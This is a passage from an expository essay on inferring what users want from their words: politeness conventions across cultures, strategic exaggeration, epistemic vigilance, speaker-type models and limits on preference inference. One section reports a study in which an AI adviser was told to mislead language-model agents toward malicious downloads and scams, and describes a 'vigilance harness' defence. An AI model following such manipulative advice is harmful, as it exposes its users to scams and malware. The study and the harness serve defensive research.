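*Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (Machino, Hofer and colleagues, 2025) compared how 23 English speakers in the UK and 26 in the US judged remarks such as "You've been very helpful". The British participants took "quite" as weaker and "very" as stronger than the Americans did, each by 0.28 on a scale standardised within each person. The difference for "quite" came from remarks with negative words such as "difficult" and "boring", which people use to complain. The two groups did not differ reliably on "slightly", "kind of" or "extremely".

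In a second experiment, with 39 people, a narrator described the same scenes, so nobody had a reason to be polite. The difference for "very" disappeared, but the one for "quite" remained, which suggests that "quite" itself means something different to the two groups.

Machino and colleagues then fitted versions of the politeness model in which the two countries shared some parameters and differed in others. Whether the groups need separate models depends on how heavily the comparison penalises extra parameters. With a light penalty (AIC), the best version gave each country its own value for every parameter, but with a heavier one (BIC), the best version varied only the meaning of "quite". The term for kindness hardly improved the fit. Machino and colleagues suspect that a single value per country averaged over communities with different habits, and suggest modelling variation within countries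 as well as between them.

### One speaker model for two groups

Training one speaker model on everyone's words can cause larger errors than these small differences suggest. For example, there might be two equally large groups of travellers, one courteous and one direct. In each group, half strongly dislike layovers and half mildly dislike them, but the courteous travellers put everything one step more gently than the direct ones.

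| Traveller | "It's too long" | "It's fine, maybe a bit long" | "It's fine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, strong dislike | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Direct, mild dislike | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Courteous, strong dislike | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Courteous, mild dislike | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Pooled, strong dislike | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Pooled, mild dislike | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The pooled model predicts the whole population's words perfectly. After one remark, it gives strong dislike a probability of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, depending on the phrase. The next table shows the average probability it gives to strong dislike for each kind of traveller.

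| Traveller | Separate models | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, strong dislike | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Courteous, strong dislike | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Direct, mild dislike | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Courteous, mild dislike | 0.32 | 0.26 |

The pooled learner treats equal dislikes unequally, and it ranks a direct traveller with a mild dislike above a courteous one with a strong dislike. Suppose avoiding a layover is worth 1 to travellers with a strong dislike and 0.2 to those with a mild one, and a nonstop flight costs the equivalent of 0.7 more. The pooled learner books the nonstop flight only after "It's too long", so among travellers who strongly dislike layovers, 80% of the direct ones get nonstop flights and none of the courteous ones do. With a separate model for each group, 80% of both would get them.

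More remarks make the ranking worse if the pooled learner treats each one as independent. In ten typical remarks, a courteous traveller with a strong dislike says "maybe a bit long" eight times and "It's fine" twice. The hedge is equally likely under both opinions in the pooled model, so only the two "It's fine" remarks change the estimate, and the probability of strong dislike falls to 6%. For a direct traveller with a mild dislike, who says "It's too long" twice in ten remarks, the probability of strong dislike rises to 94%. The ten remarks also show which convention each traveller follows, but a pooled model cannot represent that.

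The pooled model is even less accurate for a smaller group. If courteous travellers supply only 10% of the training data, it gives strong dislike a probability of 0.26 after they hedge, when the correct probability is 0.8. Choosing a model by nationality isn't a safe correction, because the learner may misclassify a direct traveller as courteous. It would then give their "maybe a bit long" a 0.8 probability of concealing strong dislike, when the correct probability is 0.2.

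### Tests across languages

Some evaluations suggest that language models apply one group's conventions to another. Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, tested five models on taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often decline what they want or offer what they expect the other person to refuse. In one of their 450 scenarios, a taxi driver tells a passenger to be his guest. A passenger who follows the convention insists on paying. A learner that took the offer literally would infer that the driver doesn't want the fare and get the sign of the reward wrong.

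The models responded appropriately 34% to 42% of the time when the situation called for taarof, compared with 76% to 93% when it called for directness. They had the most trouble with requests and compliments. In a smaller set of scenarios, 11 native Persian speakers averaged 81.8%, 11 heritage speakers 60.0% and 11 people with no Iranian background 42.3%. An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's responses as polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations.

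When Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian, GPT-4o's score rose by 33 percentage points and DeepSeek V3's rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. Both models had therefore learned something about the convention that they didn't apply in English, even though the English scenarios said the conversation took place in Iran. People can keep their conventions when they switch languages, so an assistant may interpret Persian speakers less accurately when they write in English.

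The models date from 2024, and training on examples of taarof substantially improved the one model that the researchers adapted. The test scores a model's reply rather than what it infers about the other person's wishes, so a model could correctly infer what the driver wants and still accept the free ride. A direct test of the pooled-model error would assign speakers from two groups the same dislike, let them express it in their own words, and compare the strength of dislike that a learner infers for each group. Neither the taarof test nor the studies of uncertainty words did this, so there is good evidence that models misapply conventions but none yet on how much this distorts the rewards they infer.

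## Speakers with aims of their own

Suppose a company's staff share one travel assistant and one travel budget. An employee who minds layovers only slightly may tell the assistant "I can't do layovers" because colleagues are asking for nonstop flights too. The employee gains by misleading the assistant, even though it is supposed to serve them. Speakers in the mushroom model also overstate values, but they do so to steer the listener to an option that both want, whereas the employee wants a booking that the assistant would turn down if it knew how little they mind layovers.

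A single user can have a similar motive. A traveller who suspects that the assistant cares too much about price might say "I never fly before nine" when they only mildly prefer later flights. If the suspicion is right, the exaggeration cancels out the assistant's error. If it is wrong, the traveller pays too much for late flights. Assistants also read text from people and businesses they don't serve, such as a hotel that describes its own rooms or a colleague who earns a bonus for recommending an airline. All these speakers choose their words for the effect on the assistant, unlike the traveller who tosses a coin between two phrases.

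### How much an interested speaker can credibly say

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information gets through when talk is free and the two sides want different things. In the office example, let θ be the amount the assistant would spend on an employee's comfort if it knew how much they minded layovers. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and the assistant considers every value equally likely. The employee knows θ but wants 0.1 more. If the assistant spends $a$, each side loses the square of the distance from what it wants:

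$$\text{learner's loss} = (a-\theta)^2, \qquad \text{speaker's loss} = (a-\theta-0.1)^2$$

Exact figures can't stay credible, because if the assistant believed them, an employee at 0.5 would claim 0.6. But a choice between two vague claims can work. Suppose employees below some boundary $c$ say "I don't much mind" and the rest say "I mind". The assistant's best response is the middle of each range, which is $c/2$ or $(1+c)/2$. An employee exactly at the boundary must find these two amounts equally good, so the amount they want has to lie halfway between them:

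$$c + 0.1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{2} + \frac{1+c}{2}\right), \qquad \text{so } c = 0.3$$

The assistant spends 0.15 after the first claim and 0.65 after the second. An employee at 0.3 wants it to spend 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both amounts. Employees below 0.3 do better with the first claim and those above 0.3 do better with the second, so nobody gains by lying.

The scale has no room for a third claim. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) derives the general rule that each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the speaker's bias. The employee's bias of 0.1 makes that difference 0.4, so three ranges would need a length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long. Three ranges would fit with a bias of 0.05, and with a bias of 0.25 or more the employee can't credibly say anything.

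### Taking reports at face value

A learner that spends what the employee asks for overspends by the full bias, exactly 0.1, whenever the right amount is 0.9 or less. Its average loss is still lower than that of the learner that receives only two credible claims.

| Learner | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Ignores the employee and always spends 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Hears two credible claims | 0.031 |
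| Takes the report at face value | 0.009 |
| Subtracts 0.1, and employees don't know it | 0.0003 |

An employee at 0.95 gets 1 from the face-value learner but only 0.65 from the learner that hears two claims. In this example, being slightly wrong about everybody does less harm than knowing only which of two wide ranges each person is in. The face-value learner also does better here than one that ignores the employee, as long as the bias is below about a third of the scale.

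The learner keeps this advantage only if it never starts correcting. A learner that subtracts 0.1 does best until employees notice and add 0.2, and then it has to subtract more. Wolitzky similarly argues that a listener who can commit to a decision rule in advance can do better than one who can't.

When people share a budget, the face-value learner also lets one person's exaggeration harm others. An honest employee at 0.5 loses a seat to a colleague who is at 0.45 but claims 0.55. If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, the ranking would still be correct, so differences in how much people exaggerate do more harm here than exaggeration itself.

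A speaker who has reason to exaggerate amounts can still be credible when comparing options. In an example that Wolitzky takes from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and earns the same from selling either. The buyer learns nothing if the seller praises both, but the seller has no reason to lie about which one is better for the buyer, and saying so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. An employee who always wants more money spent on them can likewise be honest about which of two trips most needs a nonstop flight. Wolitzky questions how robust such results are, since a seller who earned slightly more on one good would presumably recommend that one.

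### When a weak argument counts against the speaker

An employee asks for business class and gives one reason, that the seats are a bit nicer. Taken literally, the reason supports the request. But a learner that expects employees to make their best case will conclude that this employee has no stronger reason, such as a bad back or a meeting straight after landing, and may lower its estimate of how much they need the seat. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect.

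Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, model it by adding a persuasive aim to the RSA speaker:

$$U(u) = \ln P_{L_0}(w \mid u) + \gamma \ln P_{L_0}(w^{*} \mid u)$$

Here $w$ is the truth, $w^{*}$ is what the speaker wants the listener to believe, and γ is the weight on persuasion. When γ is zero, the model reduces to the ordinary informative speaker.

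They tested the model with a game called the Stick Contest. A judge decides whether five sticks, which only two contestants can see, are longer than five inches on average. One contestant wins if the judge says "longer" and the other if the judge says "shorter", and each may show one stick. If every whole length from one to nine inches is equally likely, the probability that the average exceeds five inches is 47% before the judge sees any stick. Seeing a six-inch stick picked at random raises it to 54%. But if the "longer" contestant showed that stick because it was the longest of the five, no stick exceeds six inches, and the probability falls to 3%.

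Barnett and colleagues first asked 723 people which stick from a sample set each contestant would show, then had them judge a new set. About two thirds expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these people saw a weak one, their average rating was 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral and higher numbers favour the contestant. The others averaged 50.1. The model predicts this link with expectations, but the researchers measured those expectations rather than manipulating them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

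A competing explanation, which doesn't involve speakers, is that a single weak cause draws attention away from all the others. Researchers suggested this in a study described by New Hampshire Public Radio (2013), in which people who received weak evidence for a Republican election win rated the win at 56.3 out of 100, compared with 64.8 for people who received none. An abstract reproduced in the online post *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* reports that one experiment ruled out the idea that weak evidence implies a lack of stronger evidence. The two explanations could apply in different situations.

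Whichever explanation is right for human listeners, a learner should treat a weak argument as evidence against the speaker's case only if real speakers lead with their strongest one. An employee with a bad back may not want the company to know about it. A learner that then lowers its estimate because the employee didn't mention a bad back repeats the legroom error, because it treats silence as evidence when the employee would have stayed silent anyway.

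Speakers with aims of their own can mislead without lying. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, by Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, gives the example of an investigator funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. A learner that checks only whether each statement is true would miss the omission.

### Epistemic vigilance

Psychologists use the term epistemic vigilance for the way people weigh a source's competence and motives before believing it. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, formalise the part about motives. Their speaker cares about a mixture of the listener's reward $R_L$ and the speaker's own reward $R_S$:

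$$R_{\text{joint}}(a) = \lambda R_L(a) + (1-\lambda) R_S(a)$$

The weight λ is now the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. The speaker chooses words by predicting what a trusting listener would do. The vigilant listener infers $R_L$ from those words, using what it knows about λ and $R_S$.

As an example, suppose an adviser recommends one of two flights. The recommended flight is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 to the traveller, and the other is worth 0.5. Without a commission, the adviser earns 0.5 from either flight. With one, the adviser earns 1 from the recommended flight. Oktar and colleagues use a rationality parameter of 10 in their simulations, which gives these probabilities that the recommended flight is the better one for the traveller:

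| Adviser's benevolence λ | No commission | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 98% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 51% |

The commission could also explain the recommendation, so the recommendation is weaker evidence that the flight is good. The commission matters most when the adviser is neither very kind nor very selfish.

Oktar and colleagues asked 77 Americans to imagine that a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommended a credit card and received a referral bonus of nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. Larger bonuses lowered people's opinion of the card, but less so when they considered the adviser altruistic. In *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), 626 people judged similar recommendations about credit cards, houses and medicines. Their average judgements correlated with the predictions of the paper's model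 at 0.94 to 0.99. But simply subtracting the adviser's incentive from their benevolence explained individual answers about equally well (31.9% of the variance, compared with 31.7% for the model).

A second experiment with 555 people separated the two explanations by letting adviser and listener gain together, for example by splitting the referral bonus. Larger bonuses increased trust. The model's correlations were 0.96 in all three scenarios, while the subtraction rule's ranged from −0.21 to −0.59. The researchers had excluded 83 people who didn't understand that the gains were shared, so the result shows how people reason once they understand the incentives. Users nearly always gain from getting what they ask for, and the result suggests that a learner shouldn't doubt them for this reason unless they would also gain from a false estimate of what they want.

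People are better at some kinds of vigilance than others. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) had people guess the size and position of a rectangle from clues given by informants with different intentions. The paper reports limits in how participants reasoned about random and deliberately misleading clues.

### How language models judge motives

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments. In the first, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated a number, then saw another player's answer, either as advice or as something they had secretly observed. Like people, both models changed their estimates less after advice than after spying. But when the models reasoned step by step, they moved more than 60% of the way towards the other answer in three of four cases, while people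 moved 34% of the way after advice and 37% after spying.

The second experiment gave ten language models the same recommendations from strangers, friends and partners. The judgements of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B correlated with people's at 0.92 to 0.94. To test whether each language model was consistent, Wu and colleagues also fed its own ratings of the speakers' trustworthiness and incentives into the vigilance model. The resulting predictions correlated with the language model's judgements at 0.79 to 0.91 for these four, about 0.7 for the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. When DeepSeek-R1 advised a user instead of deciding for itself, its correlation fell from 0.79 to −0.14.

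The third experiment used 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. For the three models tested, which are now old, the correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a sentence that asked the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them to between 0.03 and 0.31. The correlations measure consistency, not accuracy, because nobody checked how good the products were.

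*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, on 24 tasks. The models had to find a safe download among real malicious websites, pick the best deal from listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 acted as an adviser that knew the right answer and was told either to help or to mislead them. Without advice, the models succeeded about 71% of the time. Honest advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice lowered it to about 31%.

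The models could tell good advice from bad when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they gave an average rating of −0.47 to actions that malicious advisers recommended and 0.54 to actions that honest advisers recommended. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models are too trusting to assess advice this way unprompted. The advisers in the study recommended ways to reach a fixed goal and did not describe what anyone wanted, so the result applies most directly to an assistant that reads a hotel's or seller's words on a user's behalf.

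Models may also start with too kind a view of people. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) used a story about a doctor who discovers a colleague billing an insurer for treatments that never happened. Earlier studies had asked people to rate the doctor's motives on a six-point scale. When the doctor reported the fraud, four Claude models, including Fable 5.1, rated concern for others 0.59 to 1.59 points higher than people did, and intent to harm the colleague 0.08 to 1.71 points lower.

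In a similar story about an insurance employee, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people's own explanations mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues. Gemma 4 12B mentioned such a wish in at most 1% of its explanations. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%, so the model can infer malice but seldom does without a stated reason.

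Wu and Shi also used linear probes to compare Gemma's ratings with its internal activity. The low ratings for malice matched weak internal signals, but the ratings for duty and concern for others were higher than the internal signals suggested. Asking a model how benevolent a speaker is may therefore produce a higher rating than its internal activity supports. The characters are fictional, so nobody can say whether people or models judged them correctly. But if a learner assumes that an adviser on commission has a benevolence of 0.8 when the real figure is 0.2, it will be 95% sure of a recommendation when it should be 51% sure.

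### What suspicion costs

A learner can also err by trusting too little. Watson and Morgan, in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, note that people in experiments often make too little use of helpful advice. In their two-player task, competitive incentives encouraged players to give dishonest advice and made them less influenced by the advice they received.

Robinson and colleagues measured this loss in language models. They built a "vigilance harness", which separately asks the model what it would do without advice and how it rates the advised action. The harness starts with a trust of 0.5 in the adviser and updates that trust from the ratings. It replaces the model's own choice with the advised action only if trust exceeds the model's estimated success rate without advice. The table combines their average results.

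| | Malicious adviser | Honest adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Model with advice | 31% | 91% |
| Model with advice and harness | 67% | 74% |
| Model without advice | 71% | 71% |

The harness removes most of the harm from malicious advice, but also most of the benefit from honest advice. On these averages, it beats ordinary trust only if more than about 32% of advisers are malicious, and above about 39% the model would do better to ignore advice. Part of the reason is that the harness's formula raises trust in an honest adviser from 0.5 to only 0.57 when the suggestion gets the average rating of 0.54, while the models' success rate without advice is around 0.7. A simpler repair, a prompt warning that advice may be manipulative, recovered 18 percentage points with malicious advisers and lost 16 with honest ones.

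Correcting for exaggeration can also make honest users worse off than dishonest ones. Suppose half of the employees in the office example report their true θ and half add 0.2. A learner given only the average exaggeration subtracts 0.1 from every report. If two employees both need 0.5, the honest one gets 0.4 and the one who exaggerates gets 0.6. Once honest employees notice this, they have a reason to exaggerate too.

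## Working out what kind of speaker one is hearing

Correcting everyone for the average amount of exaggeration penalises honest employees. Averaging over careful and careless speakers, or courteous and direct ones, misjudges individuals in the same way. One fix is to treat the speaker's traits as unknown and infer them together with the reward. The learner lists several types of speaker, works out what the words would imply about the reward if each type had said them, and gives more weight to the types that explain the words well.

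### Summing over speaker types

Write $t$ for the speaker's type, such as careful or careless. After $n$ utterances, the learner's belief about the reward is

$$P(w \mid u_{1:n}, s_{1:n}) \propto P(w) \sum_t P(t) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_{S_1}(u_i \mid w, s_i, t)$$

The product multiplies the probabilities of each thing the person has said, assuming a particular type and reward. The sum adds these products across types, weighted by the learner's estimate of how common each type is. The sum is outside the product because the person's type stays the same from one request to the next.

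In the flight example, the learner was 1,800 to 1 sure that the traveller valued the airline after hearing "the JetBlue one" five times. It assumed a β of 3. Now let it allow a 40% chance that the traveller picks phrases at random throughout. The probabilities of five mentions in a row are

$$P(5 \mid A) = 0.6 \times 0.818^5 + 0.4 \times 0.5^5 \approx 0.232$$

$$P(5 \mid B) = 0.6 \times 0.182^5 + 0.4 \times 0.5^5 \approx 0.0126$$

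The odds are now about 18 to 1. A careful traveller who values price would almost never name JetBlue five times in a row, but one who picks at random would do so 3% of the time, so the learner can no longer dismiss random choice as an explanation.

| Requests so far | Odds for the airline, β fixed at 3 | Odds for the airline, type unknown | Probability of random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for JetBlue | 4.5 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 | 40% |
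| 5 for JetBlue | 1,800 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 10% |
| 11 for JetBlue, 9 for the cheap flight | 20 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 | 98% |

This learner gains most in the last row. A careful traveller hardly ever splits 11 to 9, so the learner can infer from the split that the words contain little information. The careless traveller from the earlier example had a β of 0.5, which is not on this learner's list of types, but the list still keeps it from becoming overconfident. The learner needs 16 mentions of JetBlue in 20 requests to become 95% sure of the airline, exactly as many as a learner that knows the correct β.

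This protection makes the AI underconfident when the traveller is careful. If the traveller really does have a β of 3, the odds after five mentions should be 1,800 to 1, and 18 to 1 is far too low.

The result also depends on carelessness being a lasting trait. If every traveller instead had a 40% chance of being distracted at each request, independently of the other requests, the learner should average the probabilities for each request separately, as Lin and colleagues do with their two motives. Five mentions would then give odds of 55 to 1.

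### Individuals who vary around a group

The 40% has to come from somewhere. If it comes from other people's behaviour, the learner needs a model with two levels, one for the individual and one for the group. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, developed such a model for what words mean to different people. With a reward added, it becomes

$$P(w_k, t_k, \Theta \mid D_k) \propto P(D_k \mid w_k, t_k)\,P(w_k)\,P(t_k \mid \Theta)\,P(\Theta)$$

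Here $D_k$ is everything the learner has heard from person $k$, and $\Theta$ describes features of the group, such as the share of its members who choose phrases at random. What one person says changes the learner's beliefs about the group, and those beliefs determine what it expects of the next person.

For instance, a travel assistant might start by giving its 40% estimate the same weight as if it had already met five people, two of whom chose at random. It then gets to know ten employees of a firm. If one of them chooses at random, the assistant estimates a probability of 3/15, or 20%, that a new employee will too, and five mentions of JetBlue give odds of 47 to 1. If nine of the ten choose at random, the probability is 11/15, and the same five mentions give odds of only 5 to 1.

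Modelling each speaker's type also corrects the pooled learner's worst error. After a courteous traveller with a strong dislike said "maybe a bit long" eight times and "It's fine" twice, the pooled learner gave strong dislike a probability of only 6%. Direct travellers in that example never say "It's fine", so a learner that infers the speaker's convention can identify the traveller as courteous the first time it hears the phrase. It can then interpret the eight hedges correctly, and it reaches odds of 4,096 to 1 in favour of strong dislike.

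People also change over time. Hawkins and colleagues allow for this by giving older observations less weight. They justify this discount as a further level of the same model, in which each person varies from one occasion to the next. In several of their simulations, an observation loses a fifth of its remaining weight with every new trial, so the learner never has more than five observations' worth of evidence about anyone, no matter how many trials there are.

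### How people adjust to a speaker

People seem to make similar inferences. In Schuster and Degen's *I know what you're probably going to say* (2020), participants watched videos of a speaker telling a child what to expect from a gumball machine. When 60% of the gumballs were blue, the colour the child wanted, a cautious speaker said "You might get a blue one" and a confident speaker said "You'll probably get a blue one".

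After 20 such videos, participants expected the two speakers to describe new machines differently. The difference remained when participants watched 25 videos in which both speakers said "might" and "probably" equally often, so they had learned more than which word each speaker favoured. In a last experiment, 78 people took "might" and "probably" to mean a larger share of the right gumballs when the cautious speaker said them.

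Schuster and Degen compared explanations of these results. Listeners may learn what a word means to the speaker, such as how likely an event must be before the speaker calls it probable, or they may learn which words the speaker avoids. If someone never says "almost certainly", their "probably" can mean anything up to 100%. A model that learned both traits explained 93% of the variance in how people interpreted the words, compared with 66% for a model that learned neither. A reward learner that adjusts a single number for each speaker would not distinguish between the two traits.

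Each participant heard only one speaker, so they may have been adapting to the situation rather than to the speaker. However, *Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions* reports that listeners formed separate expectations for different speakers. Listeners vary in how much they adapt, according to *Working memory updating modulates adaptation to speaker-specific use of uncertainty expressions*.

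Hawkins and colleagues tested whether people also generalise from individuals to a group. They put 92 people into 23 groups of four and had them describe abstract shapes to each other by chat, with three partners in turn. Descriptions got shorter over repeated rounds with the same partner and longer again when the partner changed, but each new partner's first description was shorter than the previous partner's first.

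Only the two-level model predicts the full pattern. A listener who treats all partners as the same would not start again with a new one, and a listener who treats each partner separately would start from nothing every time. Practice at describing shapes could explain the shorter openings, but not why members of the same group came to use the same words and different groups used different ones.

*A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) reviews other experiments, on speakers whose words are a poor guide to what they mean, and several match mistakes a reward learner can make. Someone who hears "pick up the tall cup" normally looks at the tall cup sooner if there is also a short one, because "tall" suggests a contrast. Grodner and Sedivy found no sign of this when the speaker was said to have a language impairment, added needless words and misnamed objects. Gardner and colleagues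 later got the same result from the speaker's behaviour alone. A reward learner that adjusted in the same way would stop inferring from "the cheap JetBlue flight" that a traveller cares about price once it knew that the traveller often adds needless adjectives.

Listeners also make allowances for omissions. "Some people have noses with two nostrils" is true but oddly weak, and Fairchild and Papafragou's participants thought it made more sense when they believed a non-native speaker had written it. In a follow-up, people were about twice as likely to attribute a non-native speaker's omission to inability. A reward learner that made the same allowance would conclude less from a traveller not mentioning legroom if the traveller may not know how to ask for it.

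These allowances can go wrong when they rest on a stereotype. In an experiment by Lev-Ari, listeners heard "click the ferry" while looking at a screen of mostly imaginary creatures. "Ferry" sounds like "fairy" in the local dialect, and listeners were more likely to click on a mermaid instead of the ferry when the speaker was non-native. The speaker had said the right word, but the listeners trusted their own expectations more. An assistant that trusts non-native speakers less would likewise be slower to notice when a non-native traveller wants something unusual.

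People generalise from only some of what they hear. Pogue and colleagues found that listeners who had heard a speaker leave out necessary adjectives expected further vague instructions from that speaker, but hearing a speaker add unnecessary adjectives had no comparable effect. Wu and Cai's model treats a partner's traits as fixed, so it describes how listeners use their picture of a speaker but not how they form it.

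### The Build What I Mean benchmark

*When Contextual Inference Fails* by Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) examines whether language models make such adjustments. In their benchmark, Build What I Mean, a model stacks coloured blocks on a grid by following written instructions from two partners in turn. Some instructions are incomplete. A partner might ask for a stack of three green blocks and then for "a yellow stack" beside it, without giving a height. The natural inference is that the yellow stack should also have three blocks.

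This inference is always right for the partner Pragmatic Pia, but it is right for only four of Literal Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions. Each partner also gives eight complete instructions, which the model can take literally. After every attempt, the model is shown the structure its partner had in mind, so it can learn how reliable the inference is for each partner.

In the first experiment, each model completed 30 sessions and rated its confidence in each structure from 1 to 4. In the second, models could ask one question before building. They earned 10 points for a correct structure, and lost 10 for a wrong one and 5 for asking a question. The scores in the last row are calculated from the published accuracies and numbers of questions.

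| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence gap between Pia and Lisa, incomplete instructions | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| Made the natural inference with Pia | 98% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| Made the natural inference with Lisa | 79% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Questions to Pia, in 20 trials | 0.25 | 11.75 | 8.5 |
| Questions to Lisa, in 20 trials | 0 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Correct structures when questions were possible | 73.1% | 85.6% | 89.4% |
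| Average score per session | 184 | 166 | 225 |

All three models were less confident about Lisa's incomplete instructions than about Pia's, though Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly. None lost confidence in Lisa's complete instructions, so they connected the errors with the missing information and not with Lisa in general. GPT-5.1 adapted much as people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro also became less confident about incomplete instructions from Lisa, but remained less confident after the speaker changed to Pia.

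Yet the models barely distinguished between the partners when they could ask questions. GPT-5.1 asked one question across all its sessions. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about nearly every incomplete instruction from either partner, so it scored lowest even though it built more correct structures than GPT-5.1. Asking a question raises the expected score only if the model's best guess has less than a 75% chance of being right. A model that built without mistakes, asked Lisa about all 12 of her incomplete instructions and never asked Pia would score 340.

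No model could have identified the partners from the start. But a learner that initially considered both types equally likely would need very little evidence to tell them apart. A single wrong inference proves that the partner isn't Pia. If the learner first asks and the answer matches its guess, the chance that its next guess will be right rises from 67% to 83%, which is high enough to stop asking.

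The models' comments suggest why they didn't do this. When asked to compare the partners, they described Pia's instructions as easier to follow and Lisa's as leaving out more information, although both partners had left out the same amount. The models had detected a difference but attributed it to the wrong trait. A model that attributes the problem to missing information will ask whenever information is missing.

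People did better in an earlier experiment with the same instructions, even though nobody answered their questions. Half of the participants (40 people) asked at least one question, and this group asked questions on 37.1% of Lisa's trials and 27.5% of Pia's.

The second experiment is small, with only four sessions per model, so Claude Opus 4.5's extra question per session for Lisa means a total of 38 questions instead of 34. All three models date from 2025, and their developers have released stronger ones since. The selection of models was also favourable, because Bila and colleagues had dropped Grok 4.1 and Llama 3 70B after a pilot in which both models' confidence stayed at the maximum.

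### Different rewards behind the same words

After every trial, Build What I Mean shows the model what its partner meant. But a reward learner usually has only the speaker's words, and two combinations of reward and speaker type can make the same words equally likely.

A learner cannot tell whether a traveller is courteous or direct if the traveller only ever says "It's fine, maybe a bit long". A courteous traveller with a strong dislike of layovers says this 80% of the time, and so does a direct traveller with a mild dislike. After a hundred such remarks, the learner is sure it is hearing one of these two kinds of traveller, but the probability of strong dislike is still 50%.

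*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this result. It splits a person into a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can be defined to behave in the observed way whatever the reward is. Knowing exactly what a person would do in every situation therefore doesn't reveal what they want.

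A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails too, given a reasonable way of measuring simplicity. Applied to the traveller who keeps asking for JetBlue, the simplest explanations include these:

- The traveller wants nothing and says "the JetBlue one" regardless.
- The traveller's only wish is to say "the JetBlue one".
- The traveller wants to avoid saying it and always does the opposite of what they want.

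Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of someone's preferences and biases is probably more complex than any of these because it contains far more detail. They prove that reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the original, so choosing the simpler explanation cannot even establish whether the person likes or dislikes something.

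Sarcasm makes this reversal a practical concern. If the learner allows a 5% chance that the traveller consistently favours the phrase for the feature they don't value, the odds for the airline cannot exceed 19 to 1. They reach 18.8 to 1 after five mentions, and further mentions barely raise them.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner cannot rely on observation alone. It also needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people probably want or how sensibly they pursue it. People understand one another fairly well, so they must share some of these assumptions. In the formula for summing over types, the list of types and the weights $P(t)$ are the normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that a learner cannot infer a speaker model without any such assumptions, but a learner that starts with a short list of plausible types has already assumed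 much of what it needs.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) measured how much such assumptions help. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving through grids, including short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones. Half of the 12 had random noise added. A neural network had to learn both how each kind of person plans and what rewards they were pursuing. The score is the share of the best possible reward that a robot would earn by acting on the inferred rewards.

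| What the learner started with | Average score |
|---|---|
| The true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| The assumption that people are close to optimal, adjusted during learning | 86.4% |
| A fixed assumption that people are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| A fixed assumption that people are optimal | 67.0% |
| Nothing | 2.6% |

The learner that started with no assumption about how people behave was the best at predicting what they would do, but it was no better at inferring their rewards. On new grids, it predicted 72% of the optimal person's moves, compared with 64% for the learner that first assumed near-optimal behaviour.

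A learned planner can perform worse than an exact one, because a neural network only approximates planning. When the person really was optimal, an exact model of them scored 98.1%, while the two learned planners in the top rows scored about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of flexibility, but their results are more mixed. The exact model did well with all six noise-free kinds of people, but scored only 8.7% with the noisily rational kind and averaged 71.9% over all 12 kinds. For speech, where people are seldom perfectly consistent, a learned model could be worth the loss in performance.

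### Evidence that separates the reward from the speaker

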